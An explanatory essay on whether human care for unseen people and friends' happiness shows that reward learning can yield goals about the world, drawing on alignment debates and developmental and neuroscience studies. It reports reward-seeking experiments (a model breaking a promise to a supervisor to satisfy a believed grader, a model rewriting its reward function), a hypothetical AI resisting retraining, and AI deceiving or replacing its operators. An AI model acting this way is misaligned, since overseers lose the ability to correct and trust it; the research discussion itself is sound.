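# Human care for unseen people, future generations and gods as evidence about reinforcement learning

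## The argument from human care

People care about things they cannot sense directly. A woman may want her brother to be happy, though she has observed only his face and his messages. People also worry about strangers they will never meet, future generations and the wishes of gods. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, use this fact as evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour and penalising the rest. One worry is that such training can only produce a system that cares about its rewards, or about the measurements behind them. But the human brain also learns at least partly from reward, and people seem to end up caring about the world. Some alignment researchers take this as proof that reward can produce goals about the world. Others answer that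 human care depends on inborn circuits that AI systems lack, or that people lose it too easily for it to be very reassuring.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, describes the dispute over AI alignment as a culture clash. Many theorists expect powerful AI systems to be ruthless and power-seeking. Their critics point out that humans and language models can behave otherwise, and accuse the theorists of abstract speculation. The theorists reply that the critics assume the future will look like the present.

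### Reward signals and things unseen

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher and one of the chief proponents of this argument, gives the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. On the way, she thinks that seeing them will be fun and that the pizzeria is nearby. When she takes a bite, the taste triggers a reward signal in her brain. A reward signal is an internal signal that strengthens or weakens the thoughts and actions that came just before it. The pizza and her friends' laughter may each cause a reward signal, but neither is one. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the active thoughts, features or actions the signal strengthens. Here it might select the thought about her friends, the thought about the pizzeria, the movement of her hand, or some of each, and next week she will be slightly more likely to think and act the same way.

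She could not see the pizzeria from her office, but she knew about it through her world model, the learned concepts and predictions that a mind uses to represent what it cannot see. Much of a world model consists of latent variables, which a mind infers but never observes directly. For example, she can only infer whether her friends are enjoying the evening from their faces and voices, which people can fake.

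Most of what people value seems to be of this kind. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, set out why that is puzzling. He models a person as an agent that chooses the action *A* with the highest expected utility,

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)],

where *X* stands for all the variables in the agent's world model, *u* scores how good a given state of those variables is, and do(*A*) means that the agent's own choice fixes the action. Few of the variables in *X* are raw sense data. They are trees, cars and other people, and a perfect reasoner with a video feed still could not work out the position of every atom in a tree. More data of the same sort would not always help, because what matters may lie inside things that look alike: a smiling face may be a rictus grin. The agent need not even compute most of the variables. It only has to know how *u* changes with whatever its actions influence,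 so it can value the happiness of someone it has never thought about.

The formula contains only an estimate computed inside the agent's own model, yet people want the real thing. Wentworth wants others to be happy, not just to look happy to him. But the things he values are high-level objects in his head, and the physical world may not contain a match for each of them (ghosts are his example of one that likely has no match). The pointers problem asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a mind's model, and what "correspond" means. His illustration is an AI that learns human preferences by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People mark down worlds where mass graves appear in the news but don't notice the killing in worlds where it goes unreported, so the AI wrongly infers that they prefer genocides to be hidden.

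### Item 19 and the reply

Wentworth's problem is how to specify what an AI should care about, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and its best-known pessimist, raised the problem of how to make an AI care about it. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists several dozen reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 19, which bears on human care, he holds that there is no known way to use rewards, sensory inputs or loss functions (scores that training pushes down) to make a system's goals point at particular latent things in its environment. He argues that present methods, to the extent that they work at all, are designed only to align a system with "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward", and that no such function is safe for a powerful system to maximise. Whatever a webcam ought to show, some possible world would produce the same image while everyone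 outside the frame is dead. Item 18 applies the same reasoning to reward from human operators, since an AI can also obtain a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it.

Yudkowsky claims in this item only that no one now knows how to aim a system at a chosen part of the world. He allows that a system's goals might come to point at something in the environment by accident. "Humans ended up pointing to their environments at least ...", he writes, though they have plenty of inward-looking motives too. In his preamble, he also says he is not arguing that alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

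Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope thought that passing concession about humans should be the starting point. If a mind that cares about latent things exists, something caused it to care, and researchers can study those causes instead of guessing at mechanisms that may not exist. Turner credits Pope with the habit of asking how humans already get through any given alignment problem. The usual objection is that human values are a mess that evolution slapped together and that the mechanisms won't scale. People hold roughly equal power over one another, for instance, and treat animals much worse. Pope's side replies that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics of bird flight also governs machines that can. Likewise, they argue, nobody can rule out adapting the process behind human care until they understand why some people do care about animals. This is a good reason to do the research,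 but it doesn't guarantee what the research will find. The comparison with flight is also limited, because the Wright brothers understood lift far better than anyone understands the origins of kindness.

Turner compares people with AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an intelligent agent, to show how much they differ from the agents of alignment theory. AIXI, which no real computer could run, weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It values only what is in its own stream of observations, so it would value a convincing picture of a happy dog as much as a real happy dog, whereas people generally care about the dog itself.

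A thought experiment from the discussion of Turner's work tests whether owners care about their dog or about their mental picture of it. One button makes the dog miserable and leaves its owner believing that it is happy. A second makes the dog happy and leaves the owner believing that it is miserable. An owner who loves the dog presses the second button. A sceptic can object that the owner is still relying on a present estimate of how the dog will fare, but every mind has to decide using its estimates. The owner estimates the dog's condition, while AIXI would estimate what AIXI is going to observe, and the two estimates lead to different choices. This difference makes Wentworth's formula seem somewhat less paradoxical, but it does not settle what in the physical world counts as the dog's happiness.

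Giving AIXI a goal about the world is also awkward. Turner imagines a variant that counts the atoms arranged as diamond in each of its fifty most likely hypotheses. If this agent comes to accept a physics without atoms, the count falls to zero in every hypothesis, all actions look equally good, and it stops pursuing diamonds. Turner points out that physicists do not stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics. A change in what a mind believes the world contains is called an ontological shift, and people seem to keep their attachments through many of them.

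### Is reward the goal?

These comparisons rest on Turner's best-known thesis, that reward is not the optimization target. In his account, a reward signal changes the system that receives it by making some computations more likely to run again. What the system ends up pursuing depends on which computations were running when the reward arrived. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, which makes it easy to assume that the trained system will pursue reward. Turner thinks this confuses the tool used in training with the result.

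Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing trash, bins and arm movements at the time, so the signal strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button drives its training, it has no apparent reason to seize it. Nothing in its history has strengthened button-seeking, and a robot that steers towards tidy rooms can predict that retraining itself to press buttons would leave rooms untidy. Turner gives the same explanation for why most people do not wirehead, that is, stimulate their reward circuits directly at the expense of everything else. Certain algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner remarks that if these results applied to people, a person's learning algorithm could force them to cross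 the world for cocaine.

He adds that training selects for whatever correlates with reward as strongly as for reward itself. If a program gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. He applies the same reasoning to item 19, replying that nobody knows how to make a network care reliably about its sense data or its reward either.

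The thesis has drawn serious objections. Turner framed it for model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour based on past rewards and do not plan. Systems that plan are different. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, searches ahead and picks moves by their estimated chance of winning, and its reward measures winning. People also plan, at least when the decision matters.

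Even a model-free method can produce a network that tracks reward. For example, a machine might have two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained on it learns to pull the rewarded lever, say the left one. If the rewarded lever changes, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be trained over many such changes, with the history of its own rewards as input. After, say, five failures, it switches levers without further training, even though the method that trained it did no planning.

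Language models raise a different difficulty because they have already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued that a system early in its training has no concept of reward, and so has no reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

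The newest evidence points the other way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that planted a belief about what the grader rewards, then tested whether the models' behaviour followed that belief. In one environment, the model must either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. When the researchers trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its grading, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33% to 86%.

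This does not meet Turner's own criterion for being wrong, which requires a system that interferes with the reward signal itself and would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. Still, the model in the promise experiment gave up either the promise or the task, depending on which it believed the grader did not want. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce concern for the grader's verdict, which contradicts a sweeping version of Turner's thesis.

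The argument from human care requires only that reward produce some concern for the world alongside whatever concern it produces for reward itself, which is a weaker claim than the sweeping version makes. By Turner's own account, humans are a mixed case. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But people also die for those they love, and commonly say that they would refuse a machine that fed them a blissful illusion for life.

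### Evolution or a single lifetime

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence about humans is their evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. People do not pursue that goal, as their use of contraception shows. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that even hard training on one exact, simple criterion does not put that criterion inside the trained mind, and that this is what happened "in the only case we know about".

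Quintin Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, replies that there is another case, a person forming values while growing up, and that it has happened billions of times. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through a learning process and a set of reward circuits that produced those values in combination with a particular upbringing. Someone who understood all three would learn nothing more about the values by studying evolution. Training an AI also resembles a childhood more than it resembles natural selection, because both adjust the enormous number of connections in the thinking system itself, whereas evolution could only change a comparatively tiny genome. Researchers can also watch people learn today and even intervene, which they cannot do with the evolution that produced humans.

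Pope's best argument is that evolution could not have made humans value inclusive genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. Selection needs variation, and people could not vary in how strongly they valued an idea that nobody had. Turner makes the same point in terms of credit assignment, since a reward can only strengthen thoughts that someone is having. Children form concepts of lollipops and of people early and easily, so values can grow around those. If this is right, contraception is excellent evidence that training cannot attach a value to a concept the learner lacks, but poor evidence that training must fail to produce the intended values.

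Pope suggested giving about 60% of the weight to human learning, about 4% to evolution and the remaining 36% to everything else, including economics and machine learning results. He described these numbers as not very deeply considered, and later shifted a good deal of weight towards machine learning results. The 60% was probably too high, because billions of people share nearly the same inborn circuits and so are far from being billions of independent trials.

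The lifetime comparison is also mixed news for designers. Pope says explicitly that people are misaligned with their own reward circuitry, since most would refuse to press a button that would maximise their reward for ever and kill a family member. Turner agrees, and counts human values as a failure to internalise reward that has occurred billions of times. This should reassure anyone who feared a reward-obsessed machine, but worry a designer who hoped that an AI would adopt exactly what the reward measures.

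*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* reads evolution more optimistically, finding that human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world, which is evolution's own measure of success. If intelligent species regularly drifted away from reproduction, the essay argues, the fossil record should contain the remains of a few that did. This shows that a mismatch between training and goals need not end in disaster by the trainer's measure, at least so far. It does not affect Pope's point about the missing concept.

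### The diamond story

If values grow around concepts that the learner already has, a trainer might try to choose the concept. Turner worked through an example, a story about training an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Diamonds were an old exercise in alignment theory, picked because they avoid the complexity of human values. (In the story the AI eventually kills everyone and covers the world in diamonds. Turner counts this as a success, since the exercise is only about hitting the target.)

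The training begins without rewards. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data, and then to imitate people moving about and handling objects, until its world model contains something close to the human concept of a diamond. Trainers then put the network in control of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. At this stage "go to diamonds", "go to gems" and "go to shiny things" would all earn the same reward. So the trainers add contrast cases, situations in which a signal no longer indicates what it usually does. They set out a sapphire, or a shiny white object that is not a diamond, or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching. Only "diamond", of the simple concepts the network already has, now fits the whole pattern of rewards and penalties, so the rewards should strengthen that concept.

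The robot has developed what Turner calls a diamond shard, an influence on its decisions that it learned from past rewards and that is active in some contexts. The tasks then get harder, from mazes to chess, with a diamond at the end of each. As the robot becomes able to foresee how further training would change it, the shard leads it to resist changes that would make it care less about diamonds, because it would then make fewer of them.

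Nate Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, doubts nearly every step. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the rewards to produce many goals that only resemble the intended one, such as concern for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being near diamonds rather than for diamonds existing. Tasks hard enough to require thinking would also reward goals related to thinking. And when the system begins to reflect on its various motives, the strongest need not prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only faintly uneasy about it, and on reflection endorse the unease.

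Turner replies that near misses can exist alongside a concern for diamonds rather than replace it, and that a strong diamond shard would weigh against any plan the robot could foresee leading to no diamonds. He concedes that the shard may never form properly, and names this as one of the main ways he expects the story to fail. Wentworth adds that regular mistakes in giving rewards would teach the robot those mistakes. Nobody has run the experiment, so the story offers a candidate answer to item 19 with testable weak points, but not a known method.

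Turner had liked the diamond problem because a diamond has a crisp physical definition, carbon atoms in a particular lattice, but he came to see the definition as a distraction. In his story, the trainers reward approaches to ordinary diamonds, the rewards strengthen a concept that the network formed by itself, and the finished system steers towards typical examples of that concept. None of these steps uses the definition. People who love diamonds also seek typical examples, and few of them could draw the lattice.

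If the definition was never needed, then lacking one is no special obstacle to targeting "my friend is happy", which nobody can define either. But happiness is harder for the trainer to verify. A trainer can put a sapphire on the table and know what it is, whereas the corresponding contrast case for happiness requires a smile known to be false, and the trainer has to infer what the smiling person feels, just as the learner does.

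### Possible, reliable, chosen

The human evidence might support any of three claims, and the two camps often talk past each other because they defend different ones. The weakest claim is that a mind that learns from reward can care about latent things. The human evidence for this claim is strong, and Yudkowsky concedes most of it. It remains unclear how much reward learning contributes to that care. *Asterisk's The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's picture of the brain as a learning subsystem that starts out nearly blank and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies its goals and reward signals. If that is correct, a very particular set of reward signals produces human care.

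A stronger claim is that such care arises reliably. The existence of people who care about strangers cannot establish this, just as the existence of concert pianists cannot show that children reliably learn the piano. Yudkowsky's general reason for doubt is that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that happened to fit the training cases and fits nothing else. The inborn circuits also matter here. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, observes that a human brain can generate a reward just by thinking, which most reinforcement learning in AI does not allow for. A person can feel a pang about a famine while lying in bed. An AI system whose rewards come only from graded outputs would get no such signal from its thoughts, and might not develop the same concerns however long it trained.

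The claim that matters most to AI developers is that a designer can choose what the system will care about. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this choice can be less exact, at least for AI of intermediate ability, because such systems don't need long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. The human evidence is weakest on whether a designer can make the choice. The nearest thing to a designer in the human case is the genome, which cannot label in advance the neurons that will represent a friend's happiness. It can only build reward circuits, and whether the child comes to care about the friend then depends on learning.

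## A friend's feelings

Babies smile back at smiling faces long before they can have any idea of happiness. An inborn circuit that produces a reward signal at the sight of a smile is therefore a plausible starting point for care about a friend. But such a circuit cannot detect the friend's happiness, which is a latent variable. Shard theorists and Steven Byrnes give different accounts of how a person goes from responding to the smile to caring about the happiness, and they disagree most about what sustains that care.

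### From a smile to a lasting influence

The overview *Shard Theory* describes Pope and Turner's theory as an attempt to explain how a learner's values depend on the pattern of rewards it has received. The theory's basic unit is the shard, a learned influence like the one that drew Turner's robot to diamonds. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives friendship as a human example.

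A woman decides to spend the evening with a friend and tells him a joke. He smiles, and seeing the smile triggers a reward signal in her brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to see him and the idea of telling the joke. Those thoughts, and others like them, come more easily in similar situations. After many such evenings she has what CHAI's summary calls a "friendship-shard", which makes her more likely to choose to spend time with her friend when he is around.

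Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. Their stock example is a child with a juice shard. When active, the shard favours plans that the child's world model predicts will lead to juice, including plans the child has never tried. The woman's friendship shard likewise favours plans she expects to go well with her friend, so it can lead her to book a train ticket even though no reward ever directly strengthened that action.

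None of this requires the reward circuit to contain any information about happiness. Pope said on the podcast AXRP that most human thinking comes from learning to predict sensory input, and that reward only steers the result, using relatively little data. Forming a concept of other people's feelings helps a child predict what they will do, since an unhappy playmate is more likely to go home. Once the child has the concept, it will often be active when a smile triggers a reward. Credit assignment can then strengthen thoughts about the friend's happiness along with thoughts about the friend's face. This account does not yet explain how much of the credit goes to each.

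### Two features and one reward

A simple learning rule makes the problem precise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed it in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals, and much of modern reinforcement learning uses close relatives of it:

Δ*w* = *α* · *x* · (*r* − *V*)

Here *x* is 1 if a feature of the situation is present and 0 if it is absent. The feature's weight, *w*, is how much reward the learner expects because of that feature, and Δ*w* is the change in the weight after one experience. *V*, the sum of the weights of all the features present, is the total reward the learner expects, and *r* is the reward it receives. The learning rate *α* scales the change in weight. Learning happens only when there is a prediction error, a difference between *r* and *V*.

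Suppose the learner has two features, "smile seen" and "happiness inferred". Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each meeting with a smiling friend brings a reward of 1. At the first meeting the predicted reward, *V*, is 0, so the error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.1. At the second, *V* is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and each weight rises to 0.18. The weights keep rising in smaller and smaller steps as their sum approaches 1. If the two features always occur together, their weights rise equally and each ends at 0.5. But a face may be more vivid than an inference. If the smile is learned three times as fast, its weight gets three quarters of each increase and ends at 0.75, while the weight for happiness ends at 0.25.

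Both learners predict the reward perfectly, and nobody could tell them apart in ordinary meetings. They would differ if they had to choose between a miserable friend who fakes a smile and a happy friend they cannot see. The first learner would be indifferent, and the second would prefer the smiling friend.

The order of learning can matter even more than the speed. A baby probably learns that smiles bring reward before it has a concept of happiness. In that case, the smile's weight is already 1 when the baby learns the concept. The baby fully expects the reward, so there is no error to learn from, and happiness gains no weight however often it accompanies a smile. Psychologists call this effect blocking and have observed it in many animals. If friends only ever smiled when they were happy, and nobody ever heard good news from a distance, a person who learned by this rule might value friends'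 smiles for life without ever valuing their happiness.

Real life includes contrast cases. A friend may fake a smile, or may ring up with good news. What the learner gets out of these cases depends on what the reward signal responds to:

| Situation | Smile seen | Happiness inferred | Reward if it follows the face | Reward if it follows inferred happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy friend smiles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
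| Friend fakes a smile | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good news by telephone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the learner starts with both weights at 0.5 and the reward depends on the face, a fake smile brings a reward of 1 when the learner expected 0.5, so the weight of the smile rises to 0.55. A telephone call from a happy friend brings no reward when the learner expected 0.5, so the weight of happiness falls to 0.45. After enough of these cases, the smile has a weight of 1 and happiness has a weight of 0. If the reward depends on inferred happiness instead, the errors have the opposite signs and all the weight ends up on happiness. This happens even if the learner had learned to value smiles first and this blocked everything else, because the first telephone call brings an unexpected reward.

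So contrast cases can separate the two features, but they do not in themselves favour happiness. If someone's reward circuit responds to faces, meeting a thousand fake smiles will only make her more attached to faces. This is a serious gap in the simple version of the shard account, which starts from a reward triggered by the sight of a smile. To explain care for happiness, the account must also explain why the telephone call would trigger reward.

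The learner also has to notice the contrast. If a fake smile fools her, she infers that her friend is happy, so both features are present and she learns nothing new from the case. The weight she learns is attached to her own estimate of how her friend feels. As with the dog owner and the two buttons, this need not make her care self-centred. But she has no other access to his feelings, so if her idea of happiness is mistaken, her care will be mistaken in the same way.

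### Tofu, feta and other people's hugs

Byrnes thinks that care which rests only on association would quickly disappear. In *Social drives 1* he defines a desire, such as his own for world peace or a nap, as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. He thinks a desire lasts only while it matches a real and continuing pattern in the rewards. The brain never stops learning, unlike AI systems that developers stop training before release, so people unlearn a desire once it fails to predict reward.

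He applied this principle to friendship and sympathy in an earlier essay, *Against empathy-by-default*, which disputes an argument that the AI researcher Beren Millidge made in 2023. Millidge observed that nobody can experience the reward of every possible situation, so a brain has to learn to estimate the reward of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones. The brain's representation of "I am happy" probably has a lot in common with its representation of "my friend is happy", so if the first has a high estimated reward, the estimate for the second should rise too. Empathy would then be a by-product of the way mammals learn, and evolution would mostly have had to restrict it, for example by excluding rivals.

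Byrnes replies by comparing tofu with feta. Both are foods, they look much alike, and people can pick up either with a fork, but liking tofu does not make a sensible adult like feta. The difference between eating tofu and watching a friend called Ahmed eat it is at least as great. Someone eating tofu should chew and will end up full, while someone watching Ahmed tastes nothing and stays hungry. A world model that could not distinguish the two situations would predict very badly. Because it does distinguish them, the learned estimate of reward can also treat them differently, and it will quickly learn to do so from experience.

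Byrnes concedes that a baby who enjoys hugs may at first enjoy seeing someone else get one. In the two-feature model, the features would be "someone gets a hug" and "I get a hug". If the baby has experienced only its own hugs, each feature has a weight of 0.5, and another child's hug seems half as good as its own. But watching a hug brings no pleasant touch, so it brings no reward. The weight of "someone gets a hug" falls to 0, and the weight of "I get a hug" rises to 1. Byrnes doubts that this sort of empathy would last five minutes.

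A commenter on the essay objected that the correction might never come if other people's well-being keeps predicting one's own. Young social animals cannot survive alone, and a child who makes others happy is more likely to get food and comfort. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits when circumstances change. He did not drive as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. He added that adolescents are notorious for not caring how their parents feel, even while they still depend on them. The commenter replied that kindness, unlike a childhood bedtime, remains beneficial in nearly every environment.

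That may well explain why people are generally pleasant to one another. It is less convincing as an account of friendship, because it treats a friend's happiness as a predictor of benefits to oneself. A person who learned this way should gradually lose interest in a friend who has moved abroad and can no longer do anything for her. People do drift apart, but many are still glad to hear that an old friend is well.

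### Spiders behind one's back

Byrnes's own solution is an innate drive that produces reward when a person merely thinks of a friend. He uses spiders to explain how such a drive could work. The genome can build a circuit that detects a large spider in plain view by certain shapes and movements in the visual field. A large spider that has just crawled behind the sofa is also dangerous, but the genome cannot build a detector for it, because "there is a spider behind the sofa" is a belief, and each brain stores its beliefs in its own way.

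People stay afraid of a spider behind the sofa even when they can't see it. Byrnes infers from this that the brain generalises before the reward signal as well as after it. If it generalised only afterwards, the thought of a hidden spider would at first seem bad because it resembles the sight of one, which triggers a negative reward. But the thought alone would bring no negative reward, so the brain would soon learn the difference, and people could get rid of their fear by closing their eyes. In Byrnes's account, a learned predictor detects that the thought resembles past sights of spiders and sets off the inborn circuit. The circuit then sends out a real negative reward, from which the rest of the brain continues to learn that hidden spiders are bad.

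In the learning rule, if generalisation happens after the reward signal, it changes only *V*, the reward the learner expects, but if it happens earlier, it changes *r*, the reward the learner receives. Experience corrects errors in *V*, but a change in *r* leaves no error to correct.

Byrnes proposes that our feelings about other people work the same way. He supposes that the brain has an inborn signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). A friend's physical presence can raise the flag. A predictor learns which thoughts usually accompany her presence, and can then raise the flag when one thinks of her while she is far away. When the flag is raised, a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old regions deep in the brain, responds to how the friend seems to be doing. It produces what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, which is positive if she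 seems to feel pleasure and negative if she seems to suffer. He thinks the same circuit produces Approval Reward, which makes people want their friends to think well of them.

This is what the two-feature model was missing. If the thought of a friend's happiness triggers a reward of its own, then good news by telephone brings a reward and a smile known to be fake does not, so the weight moves to happiness and stays there. The final value is the same as in the shard theorist's story, but Byrnes's account requires a more specialized mechanism. The shard theorist's story relies on a fairly simple inborn response to smiling faces, whereas Byrnes's needs a drive that evolution tuned to thoughts about other people.

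His own objection also applies to the predictor that raises the flag. That predictor learns from experience too, and whenever it responds to a friend who is not in the room, it has in a sense made a mistake, which one would expect experience to correct. Byrnes offers part of an answer when he discusses why people tense their stomachs on seeing someone else get punched. Tensing for no reason does very little harm, but failing to tense before a real punch does a lot. He would happily accept fifty false alarms for one successful defence, so it makes sense for the brain to learn only slowly from such false alarms. He also guesses that the brain uses some 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether it is time to cringe, so the cruder system cannot draw such fine distinctions. The flag might be crude in the same way, though both the flag and the circuit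 are still hypotheses.

Millidge has moved some way towards this position. When asked why experience would not correct the spillover, he suggested that the brain has a mechanism that turns an empathic response into real reward, which could be positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. This is close to Byrnes's circuit, although Millidge still thinks that the empathic response itself arises without a dedicated mechanism.

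### Values that choose their own lessons

A shard theorist can deny that care will fade without a special drive. The learning rule takes the sequence of meetings and telephone calls as given, but people largely choose their situations, and they choose them according to the values they already have. A woman who cares a little about her friend's happiness will seek out company in which that care brings rewards. When he rings with good news, she may go round to celebrate and see his smile. If she notices that she is becoming indifferent to him and does not want to, she may arrange to see him more often. Turner's robot protects its interest in diamonds in a similar way.

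The two-feature model gives some idea of how much this could achieve. Suppose the reward depends only on the face, both weights begin at 0.5, and the learning rate is again 0.1. A telephone call with no reward lowers the weight of happiness by a tenth. The ordinary meetings that follow raise both weights equally until they add up to 1 again, which restores half of the loss. Each call therefore lowers the weight of happiness by about 5% overall, and about half of the weight is gone after fourteen calls. This takes around three months with one unrewarded call a week, or fourteen years if her choices reduce these calls to one a year.

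The numbers depend on an arbitrary learning rate, but the general result does not. A person can slow the loss a great deal by choosing her situations, but she can stop it only if she never has to experience her friend's happiness without a reward. That seems possible if the friend lives nearby, but much less plausible if the friend has moved to another continent and writes twice a year.

Another difficulty is that people can revise their attitudes without any new reward. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning, and finds that its emphasis on context fits conditioning quite well but that it neglects top-down influences. A single sentence telling someone that her friend was pretending to be cheerful all evening can change how she feels about every smile she saw. Byrnes similarly observes that the child who has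 never tried feta may stop expecting it to taste like tofu as soon as an adult explains that it is a different food. A full account of friendship would have to include this kind of learning, which the simple rule leaves out.

### Toddlers and the dropped crayon

Toddlers often help adults, but they may do so for attention or thanks. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tested whether two-year-olds want to do the helping themselves or want the other person to get help.

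The researchers tested 36 children. Each child sat on a parent's lap in front of a playhouse and watched a video that seemed to be the view through its window. It showed a man stacking cans or drawing a picture. After 28 seconds he dropped the last can or the crayon and reached for it with mild distress. The parent then carried the child inside, where the same man was reaching for the object in person. Twelve children were free to help, and ten of them helped both times. In a second group of twelve, the parents held the children back and nobody helped. In a third, the parents also held the children back, but another adult picked the object up and gave it to the man. Afterwards the children returned to the window and watched coloured bubbles while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when a person is aroused.

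The children's pupils were 11% wider than just before they went in if nobody had helped the man, and 4% wider if either the child or someone else had helped. The first group differed significantly from each of the others (*p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.006). If the children had mainly wanted credit for helping, they should have remained aroused when another adult did it. With only twelve children in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between helping and watching someone else help.

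The man had stopped reaching in all three conditions before the children left, and he was out of sight while they watched the bubbles. Their arousal therefore seems to have depended on something they remembered or inferred about him. This fits Byrnes's account, because a drive that responds to thoughts would produce such arousal. But a two-year-old has already had thousands of interactions with smiling and frowning adults, so a shard theorist can attribute the same response to learning.

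In *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) argue that the children's wider pupils are not even proof that they were concerned for the man. Pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort, and the children who saw no help may simply have been keeping an unfinished action in mind. Others may have wanted to join in a game with the adult, or to see the objects put back. In another of Hepach's experiments, twelve objects lay on the floor and the adult needed only six. Children with wider pupils picked something up sooner, but this was equally true of those who first chose an object the adult didn't need, and the children kept picking things up after they had collected everything the adult needed. In a third experiment, children who believed they had spilled water on the experimenter's things stayed aroused when another adult handed over the towel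 before they could. That looks more like guilt, or a wish to take part, than concern for the experimenter alone.

Hepach's group has some evidence against the idea that children only want order. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) tested 64 children and found that their arousal rose when one adult responded to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparison that involved no social need. They also cite earlier work in which toddlers were more likely to help people for whom they felt sympathy. Still, Pletti and colleagues correctly noted that nobody had yet directly repeated the individual pupil results. Together, the experiments make it likely that two-year-olds respond to other people's unmet needs, but they don't show whether the children do so for the other person's sake.

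Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received a material reward, a toy, for helping later helped less than children who had received none. This is a problem for anyone who equates reward with treats, because a reward signal that strengthened helping should have made them help more. Perhaps the toy strengthened thoughts about getting toys instead of thoughts about helping, and changed what the children thought they were doing. Whatever the explanation, an experimenter who hands over a toy does not control which thoughts the child's brain will strengthen.

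### Learning to win for someone else

Sympathy Reward requires that another person's good fortune can serve as *r* in the brain's learning. There is fairly direct evidence for something like this. Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), had people learn by trial and error which choices won rewards for themselves and which won them for somebody else. People learned to win for others, though more slowly than for themselves. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, tracked the prediction error for the other person's rewards, which corresponds to *r* − *V* in the learning rule. The bias towards oneself may disappear for physical harm, since people seem to be particularly good at learning to spare others pain.

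Lockwood's group also found that more empathic people learned faster on behalf of others, but that link has turned out to be weak. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three later experiments, in which 1,188 participants learned on behalf of real people in need. Attempts to change how much empathy participants felt had no effect on their learning. The researchers found a small positive correlation between empathy and learning only when they pooled all the data.

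Brain injuries provide better evidence about causes. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* compares 28 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the subgenual region, with 21 people with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. All of them learned to win points for themselves, for another person and for no one. Relative to trials that benefited no one, the patients with ventromedial damage were less accurate than either comparison group when they played for another person, and they learned less from better-than-expected outcomes. Damage to the subgenual cortex and a neighbouring part of the anterior cingulate specifically impaired learning for others.

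These findings partly fit Byrnes's view, because they show that the brain can learn from someone else's gain as a reward and that it uses partly specialised tissue to do so. They do not show whether the ability is inborn. The participants were adults who already had some concern for other people, or at least some wish to follow the instructions, and a lifetime of learning could also have produced the specialised tissue.

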